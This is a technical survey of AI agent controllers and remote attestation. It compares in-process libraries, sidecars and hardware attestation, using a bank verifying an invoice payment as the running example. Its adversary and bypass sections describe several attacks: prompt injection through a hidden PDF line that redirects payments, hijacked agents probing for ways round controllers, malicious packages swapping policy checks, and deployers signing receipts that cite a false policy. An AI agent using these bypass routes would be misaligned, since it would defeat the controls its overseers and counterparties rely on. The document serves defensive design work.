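# Attestation levels for AI agent controllers: software-only, sidecar and trusted execution environment compared

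## What a controller does, who checks it and who might attack it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, called the "harness". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, such as a call to a payment service, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. An agent controller is a program that checks each action the agent proposes against a policy before it takes effect, then allows the action, refuses it or escalates it to a person.

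A company that runs a controller can inspect it, but its customers and its bank usually cannot, even though they may have to decide how far to rely on what the agent sends them. Remote attestation is a family of methods for giving such outsiders evidence about the software on a machine they cannot examine. The strength of this evidence depends a good deal on where the controller runs. It can run as ordinary software beside the agent's own code, as a separate process isolated by the operating system (a sidecar), or inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected region that the operating system cannot read or alter. An intermediate arrangement adds a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records what the machine loaded when it started.

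Suppose a supplier's agent asks a bank to pay an invoice of 4,800 euros. The supplier's controller refuses anything above 5,000 euros, and the bank wants proof that the controller applied this rule. Although the bank can see that the amount is under the limit, it cannot tell whether a controller checked the request, since a supplier with no controller could send the same message. The 5,000-euro limit stands in for the many real rules that a bank cannot re-check, such as a rule that the invoice must match an order in the supplier's own books.

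### Checking an action before it happens

A controller has to decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a controller for programming agents that intercepts system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel to do things like open a file or start another program. It checks these calls before the kernel executes them, so a denied operation never happens. Software that only raises an alarm afterwards would do little to protect the bank, because the money may already have left.

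*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the same idea. When the agent issues a tool call *t* in state *s*, the monitor suspends execution and computes the state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) that the call would produce. If the policy blocks *s′*, the monitor discards it, keeps *s* and returns feedback to the agent. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. The monitor needs to track state because some rules can't be checked one action at a time. For example, ten invoices of 4,800 euros may each satisfy a limit on single payments, but checking them against a daily limit requires a running total.

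The idea behind a controller is more than fifty years old. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. He was worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to reach data they have no right to see. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. An AI agent is in much the same position as those users, because it holds real credentials and anyone who can put text in front of it may influence how it uses them.

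Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements a reference monitor:

1. It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is no check.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

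Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson pointed to the number of penetration exercises that had succeeded against it.

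Everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold is now called the trusted computing base. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that forward requests to language models, includes the software that the remote party uses to check the evidence. If a bank's checking software is faulty, the bank gains nothing from a sound controller.

Anderson's requirements rule out some popular safeguards for AI agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that only defences outside the model can be both tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. A rule in the model's instructions is text that the model may or may not follow. Placing the safeguard in the agent's own software is not enough either. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026 in which settings files in the repository an agent was working on bypassed the trust prompts that were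 supposed to limit its work.

The "always invoked" property, which security engineers also call complete mediation, is easy to claim but tedious to establish. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim about an experimental operating system for agents, that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through the check. A new test, which listed the paths in the running system, found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through the check. Whether a controller is small enough to test completely depends on what it has to judge. Comparing a number with 5,000 takes a line or two of code, but *AgentBouncer* relies on a second language model to judge whether a request is necessary and safe, and no one can test a language model completely.

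All three requirements concern what happens on the machine. Unlike the Air Force, which could examine its own computers, a bank cannot examine a supplier's.

### How a distant party can check

Remote checks rely on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A measurement is the hash a machine takes of a program as it loads it. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, in which the holder of the private key signs some data and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that data. A nonce is a fresh random number that the checking party sends and expects to find in the signed reply, so that an old reply fails the check.

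Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested the first two of these tools on a guardrail, a controller that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. When they altered a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement did not match in any of ten attempts. When they altered a random byte of the signed document, the signature check failed in all 100 attempts. These tests confirm that the cryptographic checks work. They do not address the harder question of who holds the private key, which matters because the holder can produce a valid signature for a false statement.

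*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary for these checks. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a standard. One of its opening examples is a bank's computer that transacts only with systems known to be in a good state.

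There are three main roles. The attester is the machine or program whose state is in question; here it is the supplier's machine with the controller on it. The verifier examines what the attester sends. The relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion, and in the invoice case that is the bank, which may also do the verifier's job itself. Four kinds of message pass between these parties and the firms that support them:

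| Message | Who produces it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The attester | A signed measurement of the controller and its 5,000-euro rule |
| Endorsement | Usually the hardware manufacturer | A certificate for the signing key in the supplier's machine |
| Reference value | Whoever approves the code | The measurement that the approved controller should produce |
| Attestation result | The verifier | "This is the approved controller", or a more detailed report |

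The verifier sends a nonce, and the attester signs the nonce and its measurements together and returns them. The verifier checks the signature against the endorsement, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurements with the reference values. It then issues a result, and the bank applies its own policy to that result. By default, the bank treats the attester as non-compliant until an acceptable result arrives. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester collects the result from the verifier and can show it to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier.

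Endorsements and reference values serve different purposes. Red Hat, describing its software for attesting containers, notes that the reference values are measurements of things like the kernel and firmware images and do not come from the hardware manufacturer. A chip maker can certify a chip, but someone else has to decide which controller is acceptable, and the bank has to trust whoever makes that decision.

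Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into a target environment, which is the software being examined, and an attesting environment, which measures that software and signs the evidence. The target environment must not be able to tamper with the attesting environment or forge evidence about itself. The strength of an arrangement depends largely on how well this separation holds. Even when it holds, the evidence describes a past state. A nonce shows that the attester signed after receiving it, but the measurements may date from when the machine started, and the machine's state can change a second after the signature.

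### Two meanings of "attestation"

Product descriptions use "attestation" for things of very different strength. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies the term to assurances about a model's fairness or performance, like those a company files for an annual review, on the same page as hardware-protected environments. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, provides for "mutual attestation" using credentials. At the lowest of three protection tiers, the private key for these credentials may be stored in a file protected only by the operating system's permissions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes "attestation-bound" certificates that a company's identity service issues to a running process after checking its properties. These certificates identify the process but don't show what it will do next.

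RFC 9334 does not settle how strong the protection must be, since it allows anything from ordinary process isolation to chips built to resist physical attack. For the bank, the important distinction is between a signed self-statement and hardware-signed evidence. The software under examination, or its owner, controls the key that signs a self-statement, so a supplier can produce one with any program it likes. Hardware-signed evidence uses a key held in a component that neither the software nor its owner can make sign a false measurement.

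### Six adversaries

Claims about a controller's security mean little without a specified adversary. Six adversaries cover most cases, and they differ mainly in what they control at the start.

An attacker who hijacks an agent controls only text that the agent reads, and uses it to steer the agent. This is called prompt injection. Ganesan recounts a 2025 case in which a malicious entry in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. In the invoice case, a hidden line in a PDF might tell the agent to pay 48,000 euros into another account. The hijacked agent keeps all its usual permissions and may probe for ways round the controller.

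Malicious code on the same host can run with the same user privileges as the agent, often after arriving in a compromised package. Ganesan cites the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, in which altered versions of the Nx programming tool gathered 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If the controller's signing key is in a file that this code can read, the code can copy the key and sign its own approvals.

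A host administrator or a compromised kernel can read the memory of any ordinary process, replace its files or stop it. Ganesan leaves this adversary out of scope on developers' machines, which is a common and long-standing choice. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the Linux threat model has historically dealt with attackers in user programs and a limited set of external attackers.

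*The infrastructure operator.* A supplier that rents a virtual machine runs its kernel on top of a layer that belongs to the cloud company. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who controls the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), the host operating system, the network and the storage, and who can alter unprotected memory and replay or forge messages. Even an honest and competent administrator at the supplier cannot keep such an adversary out with software alone.

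The adversary may be the supplier itself, a deployer who wants to deceive the verifier. Jin and colleagues design their system for the case where a developer advertises a guardrail and then skips it or runs a modified version. This adversary owns the agent, writes the configuration and holds the passwords, so it does not need to break into anything. It could send the bank a signed approval for every payment without running a controller at all.

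An attacker with physical access to the machine can open it, tap the connection between processor and memory, or interfere with the power supply. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and Ganesan excludes those on secure hardware. How safe these exclusions are depends on where the machine is. According to a review draft hosted by MITRE (2026), adversaries of embedded devices often have physical access to them.

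One party can hold several of these roles. A supplier with a server in its own basement is the deployer, administrator, operator and a potential physical attacker. If it rents a server from a cloud company instead, it is no longer the operator or a potential physical attacker, so a deception that depends on either role needs the cloud company's help. An analysis that excludes physical attack may therefore suit the rented server but greatly overstate the security of the one in the basement.

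### Enforcement and proof

Any way of running a controller must be judged on whether the policy is enforced and whether an outsider can know that it is. Bodea and colleagues require both enforceable policies that govern an agent's external actions and a record accompanying each action so that auditors can verify it later.

Enforcement and attestation can each exist without the other. If an honest supplier keeps its controller on a well-guarded machine and gives the agent no other route to the bank, the limit of 5,000 euros holds, but the bank has only the supplier's word for it. The bank might instead receive flawless hardware-signed evidence that the approved controller is running, while the agent also has an old password to the payment service. The evidence is true, but the agent can still pay out 48,000 euros. A policy can also be badly written. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that attestation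 proves the identity of code, not that the code is harmless.

Adversaries can likewise be divided into those who threaten enforcement and those who threaten proof. A hijacked agent threatens enforcement, and a supplier worried about its own money may reasonably consider only that threat and perhaps malicious code on the same host. A deceptive deployer threatens proof. The supplier does not face this adversary, but it may be the one that matters most to the bank. The supplier and the bank can therefore disagree about whether the same controller is secure without either being wrong.

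For the invoice of 4,800 euros, the bank wants to establish four things. The first is that the program that examined the request was the approved controller, with its limit set at 5,000 euros. The second is that this controller allowed this particular request, with this amount and payee. The third is that it did so just now. The fourth is that the agent could not have reached the payment service by any other route. Measuring the controller cannot establish the fourth, because it depends on the rest of the supplier's systems.

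## The software-only level: a controller that signs its own records

A developer can add a controller to an agent by loading it as a library, so that both run as one program. Microsoft (2026) published such a library in April as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of seven open-source packages. The toolkit's policy engine checks each action against the developer's rules before the agent carries it out. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives a minimal version in three lines of Python, which import the engine, start it and load a folder of rules. In the invoice case, the supplier's code would pass the proposed payment of 4,800 euros to the engine, get back "allow" and then send the request to the bank.

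The bank sees none of this. To give it something to check, the controller can write a receipt, which is a signed record of one decision about one action.

### Inside the agent's own process

An operating system prevents processes (running programs) from accessing each other's memory, but it does not separate the parts of a single process. Microsoft therefore names the Python interpreter as the toolkit's enforcement boundary. For high-security uses, it recommends running each agent in its own container with the controller inside. This isolates the agent and controller from other software on the machine, but not from each other.

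*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes in-process toolkits because any code in the same process can in principle bypass the controller. Python, for instance, lets code replace a function while the program runs, so a malicious package could swap the policy check for one that always returns "allow". The paper adds that such a controller may inspect a tool call's parameters without seeing what the tool then does, such as starting another program. Zou and colleagues are promoting a rival design, and they base their comparison of products on their own reading of public documentation. But Microsoft agrees with them on the main point, describing its toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation.

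The library can still stop an attacker who controls only text. It would refuse the 48,000-euro payment prompted by the hidden line in the PDF, because the policy engine checks the amount and never reads the PDF. This fails if the agent has a tool that runs code in the controller's process, because the attacker can then have the agent rewrite the controller.

A developer can also disable it by forgetting to load the policy files. The toolkit then allows every action by default, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode prevents this by denying any action without an explicit rule. The toolkit also checks actions one at a time, so it would not enforce a daily limit by itself.

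### Building a receipt

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format called Acta. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Farley submitted it as an individual, without the IETF's endorsement, and his company, ScopeBlind, makes the reference software. The format works wherever the controller runs, including inside the agent's process.

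The controller begins by filling in the fields of a payload. For the invoice, the payload might look like this:

| Field | Content in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| `type` | An access decision |
| `tool_name` | `create_payment` |
| `decision` | `allow` (the format also has `deny`, `rate_limit` and `require_approval`) |
| `payload_digest` | The hash and length of the payment order |
| `policy_digest` | A hash that identifies the policy files |
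| `issued_at` | The time on the controller's clock |
| `issuer_id` | An identifier for the signing key |
| `previousReceiptHash` | The hash of the receipt before this one |

Several of these fields are optional, but the bank needs most of them. The payload digest matters because Farley forbids raw tool arguments in receipts to protect privacy, so the amount and payee do not appear. The bank has the payment order and can hash it and compare the result with the digest, if both sides have agreed on the exact bytes to hash. A separate receipt type for spending includes an amount and a currency but has no payee field.

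The controller produces the policy digest by hashing each policy file, listing the file names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashing that list. If the supplier publishes the files, the bank can repeat the calculation and read the 5,000-euro limit in them.

Next, the controller converts the payload to canonical JSON. JSON, a common text format for data, allows fields to appear in any order and with any spacing. A signature covers exact bytes, so if two programs write the same payload differently, a signature made over one version will fail verification against the other. The canonical form sorts the fields and removes optional spacing.

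The controller then signs those bytes with Ed25519, a widely used scheme that produces 64-byte signatures. The bank must get the matching public key from somewhere other than the receipt, such as an authenticated page on the supplier's website. Otherwise, a forger could sign a receipt with its own private key and include the matching public key. Farley considers a signature checked against a key from the receipt worse than none, because it gives false assurance.

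Each receipt also contains the hash of its predecessor, which makes the receipts a hash chain. If *p*ₙ is the payload of receipt *n*, *C* is conversion to canonical JSON and *H* is the hash function SHA-256, then:

- signature: *s*ₙ = Sign(*C*(*p*ₙ))
- complete receipt: *r*ₙ = (*p*ₙ, *s*ₙ)
- link inside the next payload: *H*(*C*(*r*ₙ))

Changing an old receipt therefore breaks its match with the link in the next one. The link covers the old signature as well as the old payload, so even signing the same payload again with a new key breaks the match.

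Finally, the supplier can submit the receipt to a transparency log, a public record designed so that its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them unnoticed. The operator hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To prove that a receipt is in the log, the operator provides the neighbouring hashes along the path from the receipt to the root, about 20 in a log with a million entries. Farley describes a proof of concept with Rekor, a log run by the Sigstore project. Rekor also returns a signed time of entry. The time in the receipt comes from the supplier's own clock, so Rekor's signed time makes it harder for the supplier to backdate the receipt.

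### Raising the limit without telling the bank

Suppose the supplier raises its limit to 50,000 euros but keeps telling the bank that it is 5,000. If the supplier only edits the policy file, the controller will compute a new policy digest, and a bank that compares the digest with the published policy will notice. To avoid this, the supplier also changes the controller so that it applies the new file but writes the old digest into every receipt.

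A supplier can easily sign records that cite one policy while its controller applies another. In Farley's sample code, the calling program passes the policy digest to the signing function as text, along with the tool name and the decision. Nothing in the format connects that text to the rule the controller applied. The supplier has the genuine key, so every signature verifies and each link in the chain fits, and the digest matches the 5,000-euro policy on the supplier's website.

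The bank would still catch a receipt that allows a payment of 48,000 euros, since it can compare the amount with the published limit. But it cannot check whether the supplier applied the rule that an invoice must match an order in the supplier's books, so the supplier could switch that rule off, keep publishing it and send a valid receipt with every unmatched invoice.

A valid receipt therefore shows the bank that someone with the supplier's key signed this statement and that nobody has altered it since. If the payload digest matches, the statement is about this payment order. The bank can also check that the signature is recent by supplying a nonce, which Farley's format permits but does not require. The receipt does not show which program made the decision, or whether any program compared the amount with a limit.

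A valid signature does not identify who used the key. When the controller runs inside the agent's process, its signing key is usually in that process's memory, where any malicious package loaded into the process could access it. Farley notes that once a key is compromised, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect, including the genuine ones.

Receipts can also be missing. Suppose the controller writes three receipts, and the last records a refusal that the supplier wants to hide. Deleting the second receipt would break the chain because the third contains its hash, but the supplier can delete the third and leave what looks like a complete record. Detecting this requires a signed statement of the number of receipts and the hash of the last one, kept where the supplier cannot change it. Even that statement would not reveal an action for which the controller never wrote a receipt.

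Even a complete chain records only decisions. An "allow" receipt shows that the controller permitted an action, not that the action took place. The bank executes the payment and knows whether it went through, but an auditor with only the receipts does not.

### When a signature adds nothing

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe a system that checks requests between agents belonging to different organizations. Before an agent's model runs, the system compares the model, its tools and its standing instructions with approved versions. In their tests, every attempt to substitute a different model succeeded without these comparisons and was caught with them.

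Nguyen and Husain call this attestation, but they left the results unsigned. Their simulation runs all eight organizations in one process, and they reason that a signature would add nothing because "no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement". This is a good argument, and it applies beyond their simulation. A signature protects a statement as it passes from one party to another, so it has nothing to protect when the same program takes the measurement and acts on it. If the program being checked takes its own measurement, a signature protects whatever result that program records, even a false one.

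The software package that Nguyen and Husain released sends signed reports from one organization to another, and the signature stops an outsider from forging a report. But the calling agent's host produces the report, and they acknowledge that the system cannot detect false reports from a compromised host. Similarly, the bank cannot detect when a supplier lies about its own limit.

Nguyen and Husain also tested a signed, hash-chained log. It exposed changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but not the deletion of entries from the end. Anyone with the organization's signing key could build a different, equally valid history.

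### The case for software alone

A controller of this kind costs very little to run. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) and the paper by Nguyen and Husain give these times, in thousandths of a millisecond (µs):

| Operation | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with 1 rule | 5.4 µs (median) | Microsoft |
| Policy check with 100 rules | 19.3 µs (median) | Microsoft |
| Write to a hash-tree audit log | 47.2 µs (median) | Microsoft |
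| All governance checks plus the audit log | 69 µs (median), 416 µs (99th percentile) | Microsoft |
| Signed, hash-chained log entry | 23.6 µs (mean) | Nguyen and Husain |
| All checks for a request with one tool call | 174 µs (mean) | Nguyen and Husain |

The two teams used different machines and software, so the rows are not directly comparable. Microsoft advertises a latency of less than 100 µs at the 99th percentile, but this covers only the policy engine. Keeping an audit log as well raises it to about four times that. None of the times include a network connection or submission to a transparency log. Microsoft estimates that a single call to a language model typically takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so the user would not notice any of these delays.

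A software-only controller is also easy to move. Microsoft's core packages work offline and need no particular cloud service, and the bank needs only the public key to verify a receipt. According to Microsoft, the policy engine keeps no state between requests, so a supplier that later wants more protection can run the same engine as a sidecar.

This level is enough for some verifiers. A supplier's own audit department, for example, may trust the people who installed the controller and worry mainly about someone editing the records later. Signed receipts work well against this, as long as the editor cannot get the key. They can also help in a dispute between parties who trust each other less. If an inspector finds the 50,000-euro policy on the supplier's machine, the bank has signed statements that contradict it. This may deter some suppliers from lying, but it depends on an inspection, and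 a supplier could still claim that someone stole its key.

Farley's format also lets a receipt include a claim signed by an outside party, who can vouch for an individual fact. An independent accountant might sign a statement that the order behind the invoice exists, which would give the bank evidence that doesn't depend on the controller. The bank must get the accountant's key separately and make sure the supplier doesn't control it, since otherwise the supplier could sign as a fake accountant. The bank must also check that the claim is about this invoice, because nothing ties the accountant's signature to a particular receipt. This works for facts an outsider can see, which usually don't include the limit the controller applied.

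### What independent witnesses can repair

One reply is that the weakness lies in letting the supplier keep its own records. If an independent party ran the log and others, called witnesses, watched it, perhaps the supplier could no longer cheat. Each witness checks that the latest version of the log extends the earlier versions without changing them, and signs the root if it does.

Witnesses fix several of the faults described above. A supplier that has logged all three receipts cannot later claim there were only two. It also cannot show the bank one history and an auditor another, because both can compare what they received with the same public root. Farley's hash chain alone does not provide this protection. If the bank accepts only logged receipts, a thief with the supplier's key must also publish every forgery in the log, where the supplier can find it.

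The witnesses do not help with the raised limit. The supplier's controller allows an invoice under the 50,000-euro policy, writes the digest of the 5,000-euro policy in the receipt and logs it at once. The receipt is already false when it reaches the log. The witnesses can confirm that it has not changed since, but they cannot check which policy the controller used because they were not on the supplier's machine.

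Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a broader format that covers an agent's messages, tool calls and any recorded reasoning. It also relies on signatures and transparency logs. Their first goal is for the record to match the actual conversation. They do not expect signatures and logs alone to achieve this, and they plan to add remote attestation evidence about how the recording was made.

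## The sidecar level: a controller separated from the agent by the operating system

A sidecar runs the controller in a separate process from the agent, usually in its own container beside the agent's. The operating system prevents the agent from reading or changing the controller's memory. The two processes should run under different user accounts, because Linux can let one program attach a debugger to another run by the same user.

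### What moves out of the agent's process

The policy and the signing key move with the controller, so a malicious package inside the agent can no longer replace the 5,000-euro rule or sign its own approvals. The service credentials have to move too, because an agent that still has a password for the payment service can make payments without going through the controller.

*Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems* (Sharif, 2026) describes a sidecar that holds these credentials for the agent. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and Sharif's company, CyberSecAI, distributes the software. Sharif's main worry is that an attacker can tell a hijacked agent to read its own settings and print any password it finds there. His design is for Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, small groups that share a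 machine and a network address.

Adapted to the invoice, Sharif's procedure works like this:

1. The agent sends the payment order for 4,800 euros to the sidecar. It has no credential for the payment service.
2. The sidecar compares the order with its policy and refuses it unless a rule allows it.
3. The sidecar logs in to a vault, a server that stores secrets, using a token that Kubernetes issued to the pod.
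4. The vault sends the sidecar a credential for the payment service.
5. The sidecar sends the order to the bank with that credential and passes the bank's answer to the agent.
6. The sidecar erases the credential from its memory and keeps a signed record of the decision.

Sharif's rules for web services are based mainly on the request's type and address, so the supplier would have to add the check on the amount.

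How much the last step achieves depends on the credential. For a database, the vault can create a new username and password for each query, valid for perhaps 60 seconds. A payment service may accept only a fixed key, which the vault can store but cannot replace after every call. The sidecar can erase its copy, but a thief who has copied the key can keep using it.

The login token belongs to the whole pod, and by default Kubernetes makes it available to every container there, including the agent's. An agent that can read the token could log in to the vault directly and collect the credential, so the supplier has to keep the token out of the agent's container.

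*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a controller outside the agent helps. Its proxy keeps the credential and checks each exchange before the call goes out and again before the answer reaches the agent, so it can also remove records the agent should not see. The platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy, and the agent cannot change this identity by altering its request. The data owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow those permissions.

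The experiment ran 3,621 trials with four language models and simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action took effect. When the agents' prompts already contained data-handling rules, 57.6% of trials failed without the proxy and 0.2% with it. With the proxy, the agents completed 60.9% of requests instead of 79.1%, but the share of trials with useful work and no leak rose by about 22 percentage points after weighting.

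Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of the system. They assumed that every call passed through the proxy and that nobody had compromised the platform, so their figures measure how well a policy works while the boundary is intact, not how hard the boundary is to break.

### Four places to intercept an action

A sidecar proxy is one of several places to put the check. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for agent controllers, compares four:

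| Interception point | What the supplier must control | What the controller sees | How an action can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent (SDK) | The agent's code | The action, the user's request and the conversation | Code that calls a tool directly |
| Gateway or proxy | The network between agent and tools | The tool call and its arguments | A direct web request, database connection or shell command |
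| Operating system kernel | The host machine | Low-level operations, such as opening a file or a connection | A flaw in the kernel, or a program outside the monitored environment |
| Hook in a vendor's hosted agent | Only the policy | Whatever the vendor passes on | A tool that the vendor's hook does not cover |

A sidecar is a gateway on the agent's own machine. Errico rates resistance to bypass as medium for a library, high for a gateway and very high for the kernel. These ratings are judgments about designs, not measurements, and the gateway rating holds only if the network sends all the agent's traffic through the gateway. Sharif offers two ways to arrange this. One sets environment variables that direct programs to the proxy, but a malicious program can ignore them. The other uses network rules to redirect the pod's outgoing traffic, which works even if the program ignores those variables.

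A sidecar that monitors only its own agent cannot enforce a daily limit across several agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes sidecars that check local rules and forward calls to a central gateway, which tracks the shared budget. The central gateway is simpler to audit, but it can become a bottleneck, and every agent that depends on it stops when it fails. Neither the sidecar nor the gateway can control what an agent does inside a code-execution sandbox if no call leaves the sandbox.

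Kernel monitoring detects more actions but gives less information about each one. It can detect that the agent opened a connection to the bank, but encryption hides the amount and the payee. Errico therefore does not accept kernel monitoring alone as a conforming controller and recommends it as a backstop behind one of the other three.

### Enforcement in the kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a kernel controller built to catch actions that never appear as tool calls, such as those of a script the agent wrote earlier. The controller uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism that checks small programs and loads them into the running kernel.

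The system attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, and the labels spread as data moves. A process that reads a password file acquires that file's label, and a rule can block any process with that label from connecting to an outside address. Programs that the agent starts inherit its labels. A privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can then add its own restrictions but cannot weaken existing ones.

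Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history, and generated 190 sequences of agent work. Some sequences broke a rule openly, some did it through a script and others hid the violation in a file that looked harmless. The outcome counted as correct if the agent returned to compliance after a violation, or finished permitted work without interference:

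| System | Correct outcomes | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Three controllers that watch tool calls | 45.3–48.9% | 34–40% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 77.2% |

Most of the gain in correct outcomes over the silent version came from telling the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply. This feedback helps a cooperative agent that made a mistake. For a hijacked agent, the detection rate is the better measure, and the kernel's rate is much higher than that of the tool-call controllers. ActPlane missed violations mostly because the rules were badly written. A language model had translated them from ordinary English, and some were too narrow. After one round of corrections, detection rose to 94.7%.

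ActPlane's "block" rules refuse an operation before it happens, while its "kill" rules end the process afterwards, when a payment order may already have been sent.

All of this depends on the kernel. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who compromise it or who obtain permission to load eBPF programs, which a host administrator normally has.

### Who vouches for the sidecar

A sidecar needs some way to identify itself to the vault, the gateway and perhaps the bank. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. SPIRE issues an identity in five steps:

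1. An administrator registers an identity, such as "payment controller", with the properties that a process must have to receive it.
2. A SPIRE service on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central SPIRE server.
3. The sidecar asks the service on its own machine for an identity. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), this interface deliberately requires no password or key.
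4. The service asks the operating system, Kubernetes or the software that runs the containers what kind of process is calling. Otsuka and colleagues list the properties it can check, which include the user account, the Kubernetes service account and the hash of the container image.
5. If the properties match the registration, the sidecar receives a certificate that soon expires and that SPIRE renews automatically.

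The supplier therefore doesn't have to store a long-lived password in the sidecar, and a malicious program elsewhere on the machine cannot get the sidecar's identity just by requesting it. The agent, however, shares a pod with the sidecar, and so shares its Kubernetes service account. If the registration checks only the service account, the agent can obtain the same certificate, so the administrator has to require the sidecar's image hash or user account as well.

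The certificate depends on what the machine's own software reports about the caller and on what the administrator chose to register. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE identity while running in a tampered environment. This may be acceptable within one company, which runs the machines and wants correct answers, but it is a serious limitation between companies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that SPIRE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure, which separate organizations do not share. In the invoice case, the supplier controls the kernel, the cluster and the registrations, so it can have SPIRE certify any program as the "payment controller".

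### What the sidecar's signature tells the bank

Suppose two suppliers each send the bank a receipt for a payment of 4,800 euros. One runs its controller as a sidecar and the other as a library inside the agent. Both signatures are valid, and the bank cannot tell from the receipts which supplier has the sidecar. Errico requires a receipt to include the action, its context, the identities involved, the decision and the outcome, but not where the controller intercepted the action. An extra field for this would not help, because the supplier's own software would fill it in.

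The process boundary exists only inside the supplier's machine, and the signature contains no evidence of it. A supplier that wants to deceive the bank can still raise its limit and cite the old policy, because a sidecar can sign a false digest just as a library can.

The sidecar can still make the receipt more useful to a bank that trusts the supplier but not its agent, for example because an attacker may have slipped a malicious package into the agent. That package would have to get past the operating system before it could copy the key and forge an approval. However, the bank knows the sidecar is there only because the supplier has described its set-up or an auditor has inspected it.

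The gap narrows if both sides trust whoever issues the identity. For example, a hosting company might run the cluster and the SPIRE server. The supplier can deploy containers, but it cannot administer the machines, change the registrations or open a shell inside the sidecar. If the hosting company registers the "payment controller" identity only for the image hash of the approved program, a modified controller would not get the certificate.

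The sidecar's receipts also have to be tied to its certificate. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that SPIFFE binds an identity to a program and not to each tool call. The sidecar can add this link by signing each receipt with the certificate's private key. The bank then has the hosting company's assurance that the approved program obtained the key, which is better than the supplier's assurance about itself.

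The image hash may not cover the 5,000-euro limit. In Sharif's design, the sidecar reads its policy from a settings object that the cluster stores separately, so the supplier could raise the limit without changing the image. To prevent this, the supplier would have to build the policy into the image, or the hosting company would have to approve every change to the settings. The bank also has to trust that the hosting company is honest and its machines are sound, because it cannot check either from a certificate.

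### What defeats a sidecar

A host administrator can read the sidecar's memory. Sharif says that an agent that escapes its container will find no lasting credentials on the host. But he lists the sidecar's signing key and the vault token it keeps between requests among the things an attacker gains by compromising the sidecar. Anyone with administrator rights on the host can copy both, then sign false receipts and request new credentials until someone revokes the key and the token.

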